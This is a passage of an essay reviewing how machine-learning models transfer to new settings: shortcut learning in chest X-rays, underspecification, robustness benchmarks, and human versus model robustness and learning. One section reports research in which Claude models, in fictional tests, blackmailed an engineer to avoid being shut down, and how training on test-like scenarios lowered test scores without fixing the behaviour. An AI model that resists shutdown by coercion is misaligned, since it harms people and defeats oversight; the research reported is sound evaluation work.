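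Some shortcuts also work at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, in both sets of images. If COVID-19 is more common in men at both places, a network can use sex as a clue and do well at both. DeGrave and colleagues inferred that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease in the lungs, though they did not measure that share directly. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work almost everywhere and still be of little use. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model meant to detect collapsed lungs may learn to detect the tube instead. It would then miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A good score at an outside hospital is better evidence than a held-out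 score, but it covers only the kinds of patient in that hospital's test images.

The particular networks in these studies are now outdated, but the problem remains. Alex DeGrave thought in 2021 that clinical use of the COVID-19 detectors was rare or non-existent. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checks the data themselves with classifiers that respond to one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the ill from the healthy, a diagnostic model could use the same property to do so. The check found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

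*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts by blacking out a rectangle covering the lungs in X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and training networks on what was left. The networks still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74, while a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays reached 0.60. Some of that performance may be legitimate, because some diseases leave traces outside the lungs. But networks trained on whole images also did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible, which is hard to explain if they mainly use the lungs. On photographs of the eye, networks fell close to chance once the researchers hid the part that doctors examine for glaucoma, so a network doesn't always find a usable shortcut.

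*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer X-ray models with a program that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray. Adding one disease changed the models' predictions for all the other diseases tested. Ark+, which had trained on several large collections, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other disease by 20 to 58 places on a scale of 100. Some of this may be correct, because the program often enlarged the heart even when only another disease was requested. But an enlarged heart can't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs made models more likely to report a hernia.

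### Underspecification

In the cow and camel example, the shortcut has the higher held-out score, so selection by score favours it. Selection by score also fails when a good rule and a bad one score the same, because it cannot distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. Arbitrary details then determine which model it returns.

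Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people *I* grows as

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac{1}{D}\right)I$$

so early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/*D*. Take β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, or β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But with the ten-day illness about 30 per cent of the population are infected at the peak, and with the two-day illness about 4.5 per cent. No amount of care in fitting the early counts can settle which forecast is right. Epidemiologists settle it with outside knowledge, for instance by studying how long patients remain infectious.

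D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, which contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies had the same data, design and training settings, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and other chance elements of training. The researchers then tested the copies on ordinary held-out photographs, on artificially degraded ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

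| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The 50 copies, which differed in their random seed, varied in score over twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did not predict its score on pixelated ones. But most of the drop in accuracy was common to all the copies. Accuracy was on average 56 points lower on pixelated photographs, and the choice of seed changed it by two or three points.

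The medical cases are smaller but closer to practice. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random start of the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new images did not easily explain the larger differences. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one.

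Underspecification also affects simple models. Many genetic variants fall into groups so closely correlated that a formula predicting a trait can use any member of a group almost interchangeably. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas for predicting eye pressure, using different variants from each group. The formulas performed about equally well on held-out British patients but varied much more on patients from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. A person could read each formula as a weighted sum, but this would not reveal which variants cause the trait, because the data don't clearly separate the correlated variants.

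The spread was even wider among language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretraining and differed only in the random seed used for this later training. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A model that mostly checks whether the two sentences share the same words will get these pairs wrong, and the standard test contains too few of them to lower the model's score much. D'Amour and colleagues reproduced this instability and found that the seed used in pretraining matters too.

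BERT is small by current standards, but recent work cited in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) still finds that random variation sorts otherwise similar models into clusters that generalise differently, especially near the point in training where an ability first appears. The paper also criticises researchers for often studying one trained model without knowing whether their findings would hold for another seed.

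When underspecification leaves good and bad rules with equal held-out scores, a developer can choose a good one without lowering the score, provided there is some other way to tell them apart. In the cow and camel example, by contrast, the team has to give up two points of held-out accuracy to get the shape model.

### Held-out accuracy often predicts accuracy elsewhere

A large comparison of image classifiers suggests that held-out scores can still help in choosing a model to use elsewhere. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, those with higher held-out accuracy also did better on new photographs. Once the team rescaled the axes, the relationship was almost a straight line, which explained 95 per cent of the variation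 on ObjectNet and nearly all of it on a rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set.

This led them to separate accuracy from robustness. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one, and let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with standard accuracy *x*. (This β has nothing to do with the transmission rate.) The effective robustness of a model *f* is

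$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80 per cent standard accuracy get 68 per cent on the shifted photographs. A new model that gets 80 and 71 per cent has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model that gets 85 and 74 per cent would have none if ordinary models with 85 per cent standard accuracy also get 74 per cent on the shifted photographs. Most techniques that developers had proposed to make models robust produced little or no effective robustness to natural changes of this kind.

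In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues extended the finding to satellite images and wildlife photographs, reporting strong correlations across many model designs and training settings. They also found weaker correlations, for example on images of tissue from different hospitals.

The straight line is compatible with the divergence among the 50 copies of ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues compared models from many years of progress, with widely different held-out scores. The 50 copies all had practically the same held-out score, so that score could not explain the differences between them. D'Amour and colleagues found both effects on ObjectNet. A larger network, pretrained on 300 million images, scored 86.2 per cent on ImageNet and 52.0 on ObjectNet, while ResNet-50 scored 75.9 and 25.9. Changing the seed of either network typically moved its ObjectNet score by half a point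 or less, so the held-out score was a good guide for choosing between the two.

The correlation is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to use a model at all, because the hospital needs to know how accurate the model will be, not only how it ranks. The larger network was the better one and still lost 34 points on ObjectNet. Estimating the expected loss from a fitted line requires results from other models tested on labelled data from the new setting. Some methods try to forecast accuracy from unlabelled data, for example from how confident a model is or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods using 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of shifted data. Most did well on artificial corruptions such as blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts.

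The correlation can also reverse. In the cow and camel example, a model that gives more weight to the background is more accurate on the source and less accurate elsewhere. The five training sets of Zech and colleagues showed the same pattern, though with wide margins of error in Indiana. Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) that wrong labels in the training data and irrelevant features can together be enough to make the correlation negative, and that more data of the same kind doesn't fix this. So the correlation is most reliable when models differ mainly in general ability, and least reliable when they can improve their score by relying more on a shortcut. A buyer can't tell from the score alone which case applies.

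### Training for transfer

If models pick up shortcuts in ordinary training, a different training method might prevent this. The best-known proposal is invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues published in 2019. It requires data from several settings and looks for relations that hold equally in all of them.

Suppose the team collects a second set of photographs, the same size as the first, in which 92 per cent of the animals stand on their usual ground instead of 95. On the two sets together the background rule is right 93.5 per cent of the time, so it still beats the shape rule's 93. But grass now means "cow" with a probability of 95 per cent in one set and 92 per cent in the other, while the shape is equally reliable in both. Invariant risk minimisation uses that difference. It splits the model into a part Φ that extracts features and a part *w* that turns them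 into a prediction, and requires a single *w* to be the best possible in every setting *e*:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

$R_e$ is the model's error in setting *e*, measured with a loss that also penalises wrong probabilities. If Φ extracts the background, the best *w* gives a probability of 95 per cent in one set and 92 per cent in the other, so no single *w* is best in both. If Φ extracts only the shape, the same *w* is best in both, so the constraint rules out the background even though it scores better overall.

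The idea works only if the shortcut varies between training settings. If 95 per cent of the animals in both sets were on their usual ground, the background would look as dependable as the shape. If every training hospital treated collapsed lungs in the same way, chest tubes would look like a dependable sign of the condition. The COVID-19 data were worse, because one collection contained only positive images and the other only negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this defeats related methods that train a model to ignore where an image came from. Removing all information about the source would also remove the information about the diagnosis. Even when a shortcut does vary, it takes a lot of data to distinguish a difference as small as 95 against 92 per cent from chance.

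In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared such methods with ordinary training in a shared test called DomainBed. They trained on several kinds of image, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested on a kind they had left out. Earlier papers had reported gains for many methods, but when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method, including ordinary training, equally carefully, none beat ordinary training by more than about a point on average. Five years later, Yu and colleagues wrote that no current algorithm had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

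Part of the trouble with invariance training is probably the choice of how much weight to give invariance relative to accuracy. Choosing the weight using held-out data from the training sources will favour a value that keeps the shortcut. Labelled data from the new setting would allow a better choice, but a developer who has such data can train on it. The DomainBed result is also an average over particular image collections. It shows that invariance training is not a general remedy, but leaves open whether it helps where a strong shortcut varies clearly between sources.

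Changing the training data has worked somewhat better. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, training on larger and more varied data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best of these models had an effective robustness of one or two percentage points, and some models trained on a hundred times the usual data had none.

Researchers can edit training data to counter a known shortcut. Cooke and colleagues trained an X-ray model on NIH images together with copies to which their program had added a disease. The rest of each picture stayed largely the same, so the model could not use the patient's general condition to recognise the disease. On the Spanish PadChest images, its AUROC for hernia was 0.898, against 0.784 for a model trained on the real NIH images alone. The AUROC for pneumonia rose by only 0.011, and the model was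 slightly worse at detecting lung masses. Because the program added one disease at a time, the model also tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

### Training a language model on the test scenarios or on reasons

A similar problem arises when developers train large language models to behave well, because nobody can write a training example for every situation. In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude models, like those of other companies, sometimes chose harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent handling a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it can blackmail the engineer to prevent this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to reduce such behaviour.

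The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 invented scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always declined to do harm. The rate of harmful actions on the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the training answers so that the AI also discussed the ethical reasons for its choice, the rate dropped to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, it was about 1 per cent.

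A different dataset did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In each conversation, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face, and the AI gives a considered answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The AI takes no actions and is under no threat, so the conversations look quite unlike the test. The model trained on them also did best in a separate automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Direct training on test-like scenarios had lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test without improving results in such audits as much.

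This partly resembles the X-ray results. A model can learn to decline in scenarios it has effectively seen before, and a good score on similar scenarios is then weak evidence of how it will behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4 even took harmful actions more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though the name was irrelevant.

The experiments give less certain support to the explanation in the title, that training on reasons generalises better than training on examples. Reasons clearly helped when the scenarios stayed the same, lowering the rate from 15 to 3 per cent. But the success of the advice data depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the advice itself or both, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully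 understand why several of their methods work. They ran most of the experiments on mid-sized and small models, and their audits cover a limited set of failures.

Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that this training caused the difference. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train directly on such a test, because doing so makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

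## People and image classifiers on the same changed images

When a model does badly at a new hospital, a radiologist might have done badly there too, because the images are blurrier or the cases harder. Premise 3 is that people carry their skills into unfamiliar situations much more than models do. Testing it requires people and models to label the same images, before and after the same change. Researchers have done this mainly with photographs of everyday objects and animals.

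### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a second set of test photographs for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in about the same period, and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to check the labels under the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs in the same 1,000 categories.

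Every model did worse on the new test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. If a model is counted as correct when the right label is among its five best guesses, the drop for the best model of 2018 was equal to about five years of the field's progress.

Write $\hat R_{\text{old}}$ and $\hat R_{\text{new}}$ for a model's measured error on the two test sets, and $R_P$ and $R_Q$ for its true error under the distributions behind them. The increase in error then has three parts:

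$$\hat R_{\text{new}}-\hat R_{\text{old}}=\underbrace{(R_P-\hat R_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting to the old test}}+\underbrace{(R_Q-R_P)}_{\text{change of distribution}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{\text{new}}-R_Q)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

With 10,000 photographs, sampling error is about one point, too little to explain the drop in accuracy. The results also count against overfitting to the old test, a more plausible cause because researchers had been tuning models on the same photographs for years. Overfitting should have hurt the latest models most, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Accuracy on the new set was close to 1.11 times accuracy on the old set minus 20.2 points, and the models' ranking hardly changed.

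The remaining explanation is the change of distribution, and Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder than the originals. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate photographs, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test set. Nobody yet knew whether people would also find the new photographs harder.

### Five people label both sets

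In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) spent a year comparing people with image classifiers on the same images. The task is hard for an untrained person, who would have to know all 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. Five of them therefore trained on 3,000 photographs from the original set that were not used in the test. They practised the groups they found difficult, such as terriers and monkeys, with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide to telling similar categories apart. They did not train on ImageNetV2.

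For the test, the team mixed 1,000 photographs from each set in random order, and each person labelled all 2,000 over about four weeks. Labellers could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per category. The median labelling time was 26 seconds per photograph.

The team also changed the scoring so that an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, but a picture labelled "desk" may also show a laptop and a mug, both of which are ImageNet categories. Under the original scoring, a model or person who answered "laptop" would be marked wrong. Three of the labellers had earlier reviewed every distinct answer that 72 models gave to some 40,000 photographs, about 183,000 answers, and marked each as right or wrong. After the test, the team did the same for the people's answers, mixing in answers from models and hiding the source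 of each.

| | All categories, original | All categories, ImageNetV2 | Objects only, original | Objects only, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
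| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Across all categories, no person's accuracy changed by more than a point, while the three models lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points. FixRes, the best model, had been trained on a billion Instagram pictures before it was trained on ImageNet. It was level with person D on the original photographs and five points behind on the new ones. People had far more "effective robustness", as Taori and colleagues call it, than any model they tested.

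Only five people took part, and all of them co-wrote the paper. Three had also seen the test photographs during the earlier annotation, though they then took a six-month break. Persons D and E had not seen them, and their results were just as steady. The number of photographs is a bigger limitation. With 1,000 from each set, the margin of sampling error is about two points for any one person's change and slightly more for a model's. A true loss of two points among people would fit the data, but a loss as large as the models' would be very hard to reconcile with all five people's scores changing by no more than a point.

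Because people made the labels, the labels may favour the kinds of answers people give. That would raise people's scores on both sets, so it would better explain a general advantage over the models than why only the models got worse.

The result also rules out the explanation that the models did worse because the new photographs were unrecognisable or wrongly labelled. If they had been, people's accuracy would have fallen too. Shankar and colleagues point out that people's scores prove a classifier can do equally well on both sets.

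### Noisy votes and photographs with several labels

Two later papers argue that the original drop of 11 to 14 points was largely an artefact. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how Recht and colleagues chose the new photographs. Recht's team had tried to match the two sets for difficulty using selection frequency, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who agree that a photograph shows what its label says. They estimated it from only about ten workers per photograph, so each estimate was partly down to chance.

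Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains 800 rather unclear photographs, which 60 per cent of workers would accept, and 200 clear ones, which 90 per cent would accept. Ten workers vote on each, and the researchers keep every photograph with at least nine votes. About 147 of the clear photographs will pass, along with about 37 of the unclear ones, which pass by chance. About a fifth of the chosen photographs are therefore unclear despite their high vote counts. ImageNet's original test photographs had already been through such a filter, so few unclear ones remained that could pass a second vote by chance. A photograph with nine votes from the original test set is therefore clearer, on average, than one with nine votes from the pool.

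Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. Average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original set and 80.7 per cent for ImageNetV2, whereas the earlier votes had put the new set slightly ahead. Reweighting the new photographs to match the old ones on these fresh votes cut the models' average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so the team also modelled the remaining noise, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. They suspect that further differences between workers, which they did not model, explain some of the remaining drop.

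This means that models would have lost perhaps four points of accuracy instead of twelve on an exact replica of the old test. The comparison with people changes less, because the five labellers saw the same less clear photographs and their accuracy stayed about the same. Engstrom and colleagues asked workers whether a picture matched a given label, which is much easier than choosing among 1,000 labels. They did not measure how people's accuracy on the full task depends on selection frequency.

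Shankar and colleagues provide a rough check by separately scoring the photographs that people labelled in a minute or less, about three-quarters of each set. People labelled between 97.5 and 99.7 per cent of these correctly, and nobody's score changed by more than a percentage point between the sets. The models lost accuracy even on these photographs, which people found easy. FixRes fell from 96.2 to 92.3 per cent, and ResNet-50 from 86.8 to 79.6.

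The roughly eight points of accuracy loss that Engstrom and colleagues explained also suggest that a small difference between image sets can lower accuracy considerably. A careful team tried to match a new test set to the original, but used votes from only about ten workers per photograph, and chance variation in those votes left the new photographs slightly less clear on average. A hospital's images will differ from a model's training images in more ways, and no one will have tried to match them.

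The other challenge is that benchmarks allowing only one correct label per photograph mark other valid answers wrong. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models, many of them newer than those in the human comparison. With single-label scoring, the models lost 6 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted as correct, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one. The team also devised a stricter score that takes as many of a model's top guesses as the photograph has valid labels, averages the results separately for photographs with one label, two labels and so on, and gives each group equal weight. On that score, the models lost 0 to 6 points. Anzaku and colleagues conclude that the reported drop comes mostly from marking valid answers wrong, which happens more often on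 ImageNetV2 because more of its photographs have several valid labels.

By their count, about 48 per cent of photographs in ImageNetV2 have several valid labels, against 16 per cent in the original set. But the two counts come from different annotation projects. If the annotators of the new set were more willing to accept a second or third label, that alone would raise the models' scores on it and shrink the gap. When Shankar and colleagues had the same people annotate both sets, the shares were much closer, at 34.4 per cent for ImageNetV2 and 30.0 per cent for the original.

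Shankar and colleagues had already counted any valid label as correct. Their models still lost 5 to 8 points, while people lost almost nothing under the same rule. Single-label scoring therefore explains a good part of the original 11 to 14 point loss, but not the difference between models and people, at least for models up to 2020. Some newer models may have caught up with people. The ten that were best at naming several objects in one picture all lost less than a point when any valid label counted. Finding out whether they match people would require scoring them on both sets with labels made to a single standard.

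### Noise, blur and low contrast

Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested much stronger changes than the mild one in ImageNetV2 in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and bottle, and degraded them in twelve ways, including lower contrast, blur, rotation and several kinds of noise. Most of the degradations varied in steps from barely visible to severe. In a laboratory, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of random noise to interrupt further processing, and then chose a category. Over about 83,000 trials, people were more robust than three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) to nearly every kind of degradation. The networks' mistakes also became less like people's as the degradation increased.

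When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on distorted images, the networks beat people on the exact distortion they had trained on but still did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, which makes every pixel a little lighter or darker at random. Training on uniform noise did not make a network robust to salt-and-pepper noise either. Both kinds of noise look like static, and people coped with both without such training. The networks therefore failed at near transfer, which is transfer to a very similar task.

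Geirhos suspected that the networks relied on texture. He reasoned that an object's outline survives a lot of noise, while a little noise breaks up the fine local structure of an image (Quanta Magazine, *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, 2019). To test this, the group made pictures in which the two cues conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50 classified by shape about 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and retrained the network on them. The retrained network classified by shape about 81 per cent of the time and was more robust to many distortions it had not been trained on.

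So the network had been using texture as a shortcut, like the grass behind the cows, and breaking the link between texture and label improved transfer. The experiment is weaker evidence that a preference for shape caused the improvement, because the repainting also exposed the network to far more varied pictures.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy had largely closed, with the best models more accurate than people on most of 17 sets of altered pictures. They collected 85,120 trials from 90 people. Twelve of the sets used graded distortions like those of 2018, and the others were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, repainted photographs and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The models included standard networks and newer kinds, such as vision transformers, networks trained without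 labels, and CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions. The training sets ranged from one million pictures to about a billion.

The models did better than people who saw each picture only briefly, whereas the labellers of ImageNetV2 could look as long as they liked. The models with the largest training sets may also have been trained on similar pictures. Even so, the 2018 result no longer supports a general claim that image models cannot cope with noise or blur.

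High accuracy does not mean that a model finds the same pictures easy as people do. The 2021 study measured this with error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If two observers are each right on 80 per cent of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. κ is therefore 0 when they agree on 68 per cent of pictures, 0.5 when they agree on 84 per cent, and 1 when they agree on all of them. Geirhos and colleagues found that people agreed with one another well beyond chance, but much less with the models. Most models agreed closely with one another, even when they differed in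 design and training method. Larger training sets often brought a model's mistakes closer to people's, but a substantial difference remained.

The ImageNetV2 labellers had found something similar with undistorted photographs. All five people mislabelled the same ten of the 2,000 photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models mislabelled the same 27, most of them pictures of objects such as a cup or a nail. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were in both groups.

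A radiologist can often predict which X-rays a colleague will find difficult, because the radiologist finds the same ones difficult. If a model makes mistakes on different images, the radiologist's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to where the model will fail when it is transferred to new conditions, even if the model is as accurate as the colleague.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

Many networks still have difficulty with pictures that keep an object's shape but remove most other information. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated an object's overall shape from the small pieces of its contour. When they rearranged the parts of a silhouette, people's accuracy fell to 28 per cent, but a network mostly gave the same labels as before. When they kept the overall shape and roughened its edge, people had no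 trouble, but the network failed. The network evidently used fragments of outline and relied little on how they fitted together, which would also explain why it classified some ordinary silhouettes easily.

Networks have changed since then, but later experiments still find a gap. In 2026 *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compared people with five high-performing networks on computer-drawn objects covered in the texture of something else. When only the outer contour conveyed the shape, people named the shape correctly in 87 per cent of trials and the networks in 35 per cent. However, the researchers told people whether to report shape or texture, while the networks got no such instruction and gave their best answer. A network that recognised the shape but answered with the texture would get no credit for the shape. But the networks named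 either the shape or the texture in only 61 per cent of trials, so answering with the texture cannot explain the whole difference.

In a related test, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks black-and-white pictures of objects such as bananas and shovels, with the outlines broken into fragments. People join such fragments without effort, as they do when an object is half hidden behind a fence. The great majority of the networks failed once the outlines were broken, although there were only 12 categories to choose from.

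The broadest recent comparison is by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they tested people and more than 200 deep neural networks that varied widely in design and training. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories to isolate one kind of information at a time. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A further set filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall outline.

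When only the silhouette was left, the networks consistently did worse than people, and none of them reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. Matching that pattern is a strict test, because even a network that recognised fur better than people would fail it. The silhouette result bears more directly on premise 3. People seldom have to name solid black shapes, but they can do it using what they have learned from ordinary objects. The networks transferred less of what they had learned from photographs to the same task.

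How much a classifier's reliance on texture matters depends on its use. A classifier that sorts holiday photographs will rarely be given a silhouette. Some lung diseases show up on an X-ray mainly as a change in texture, so relying on texture can be correct for diagnosing them. Difficulty recognising outlines becomes dangerous when only an object's texture changes, for instance when a driver-assistance camera has to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun.

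## How well people carry learning over to new problems

Recognising a blurred photograph of a dog uses a category the viewer already has. Premise 3 is broader, because carrying a skill into an unfamiliar situation can also mean learning something new from very little, or seeing that an old solution fits a new problem. Psychologists have tested both abilities and found that people are very good at learning from very little but surprisingly unreliable at seeing when an old solution fits.

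### Learning a written character from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, collected 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems to measure how much people learn from a single example. Each participant saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The error rate was 4.5 per cent for the 40 participants, 13.5 per cent for a convolutional network, then the leading kind of image classifier, and 8.0 per cent for a network designed for one-example comparisons. Guessing would give an error rate of 95 per cent. The networks had first trained on characters from 30 other alphabets.

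Lake and colleagues also built a system that performed as well as people, with an error rate of 3.3 per cent. It treats a character as a short program for drawing it, made up of pen strokes and rules for how they join. Given a new character, it works out which strokes could have produced it, then checks how well the same strokes, drawn a little differently, would reproduce each of the 20 candidates. When the researchers allowed it only one stroke per character, so that it could not build characters from parts, the error rate rose to 14.0 per cent. When they disrupted what it had learned from other alphabets about how drawings of one character vary, the rate rose to 11.0 per cent.

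This shows that reusable parts and experience with similar characters are enough to explain what people do, though it doesn't prove that people recognise characters this way. People could also draw new versions of a character after seeing it once and invent new characters in the style of an alphabet, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

People's advantage extends beyond writing. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, a review of vision research, reports that people given fewer than ten examples learned new objects faster than the strongest convolutional networks in the comparison.

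### Combining made-up words

A child who learns the verb "skip" can understand "skip backwards" without a lesson on the combination. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested this ability in adults with an invented language, so that nobody could rely on having met the phrases before. Each instruction stands for a row of coloured circles. Some words name a colour, and others say what to do with the words around them:

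| Instruction | Correct answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | The word names a colour |
| dax fep | red red red | "fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "blicket" alternates the two colours |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | "blicket" applies first, then "kiki" |

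Participants saw 14 instructions with their answers, but never the rules behind the answers. These examples included two demonstrations of each of the three rule words on its own. Participants then answered 10 new instructions without feedback. The examples stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory.

The 25 participants gave exactly the right row of circles 80.7 per cent of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, they were right 72.5 per cent of the time. Someone guessing at random would get a two-circle answer right 2.8 per cent of the time, even if they knew its length. The figures slightly overstate how well people in general do, because the researchers excluded five participants who failed attention checks, as well as answers from anyone who could not reproduce the examples after three tries.

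In about a quarter of their mistakes, participants gave one circle for every word, as though "fep" were the name of a colour. When they went wrong with "kiki", they often kept the colours in the order of the words instead of swapping them. Lake and Baroni then asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of such instructions without any examples. Seventeen gave one circle per word, from left to right, with a different answer for each instruction. People evidently bring expectations about how a language works, which help them learn quickly but mislead them when a language works differently.

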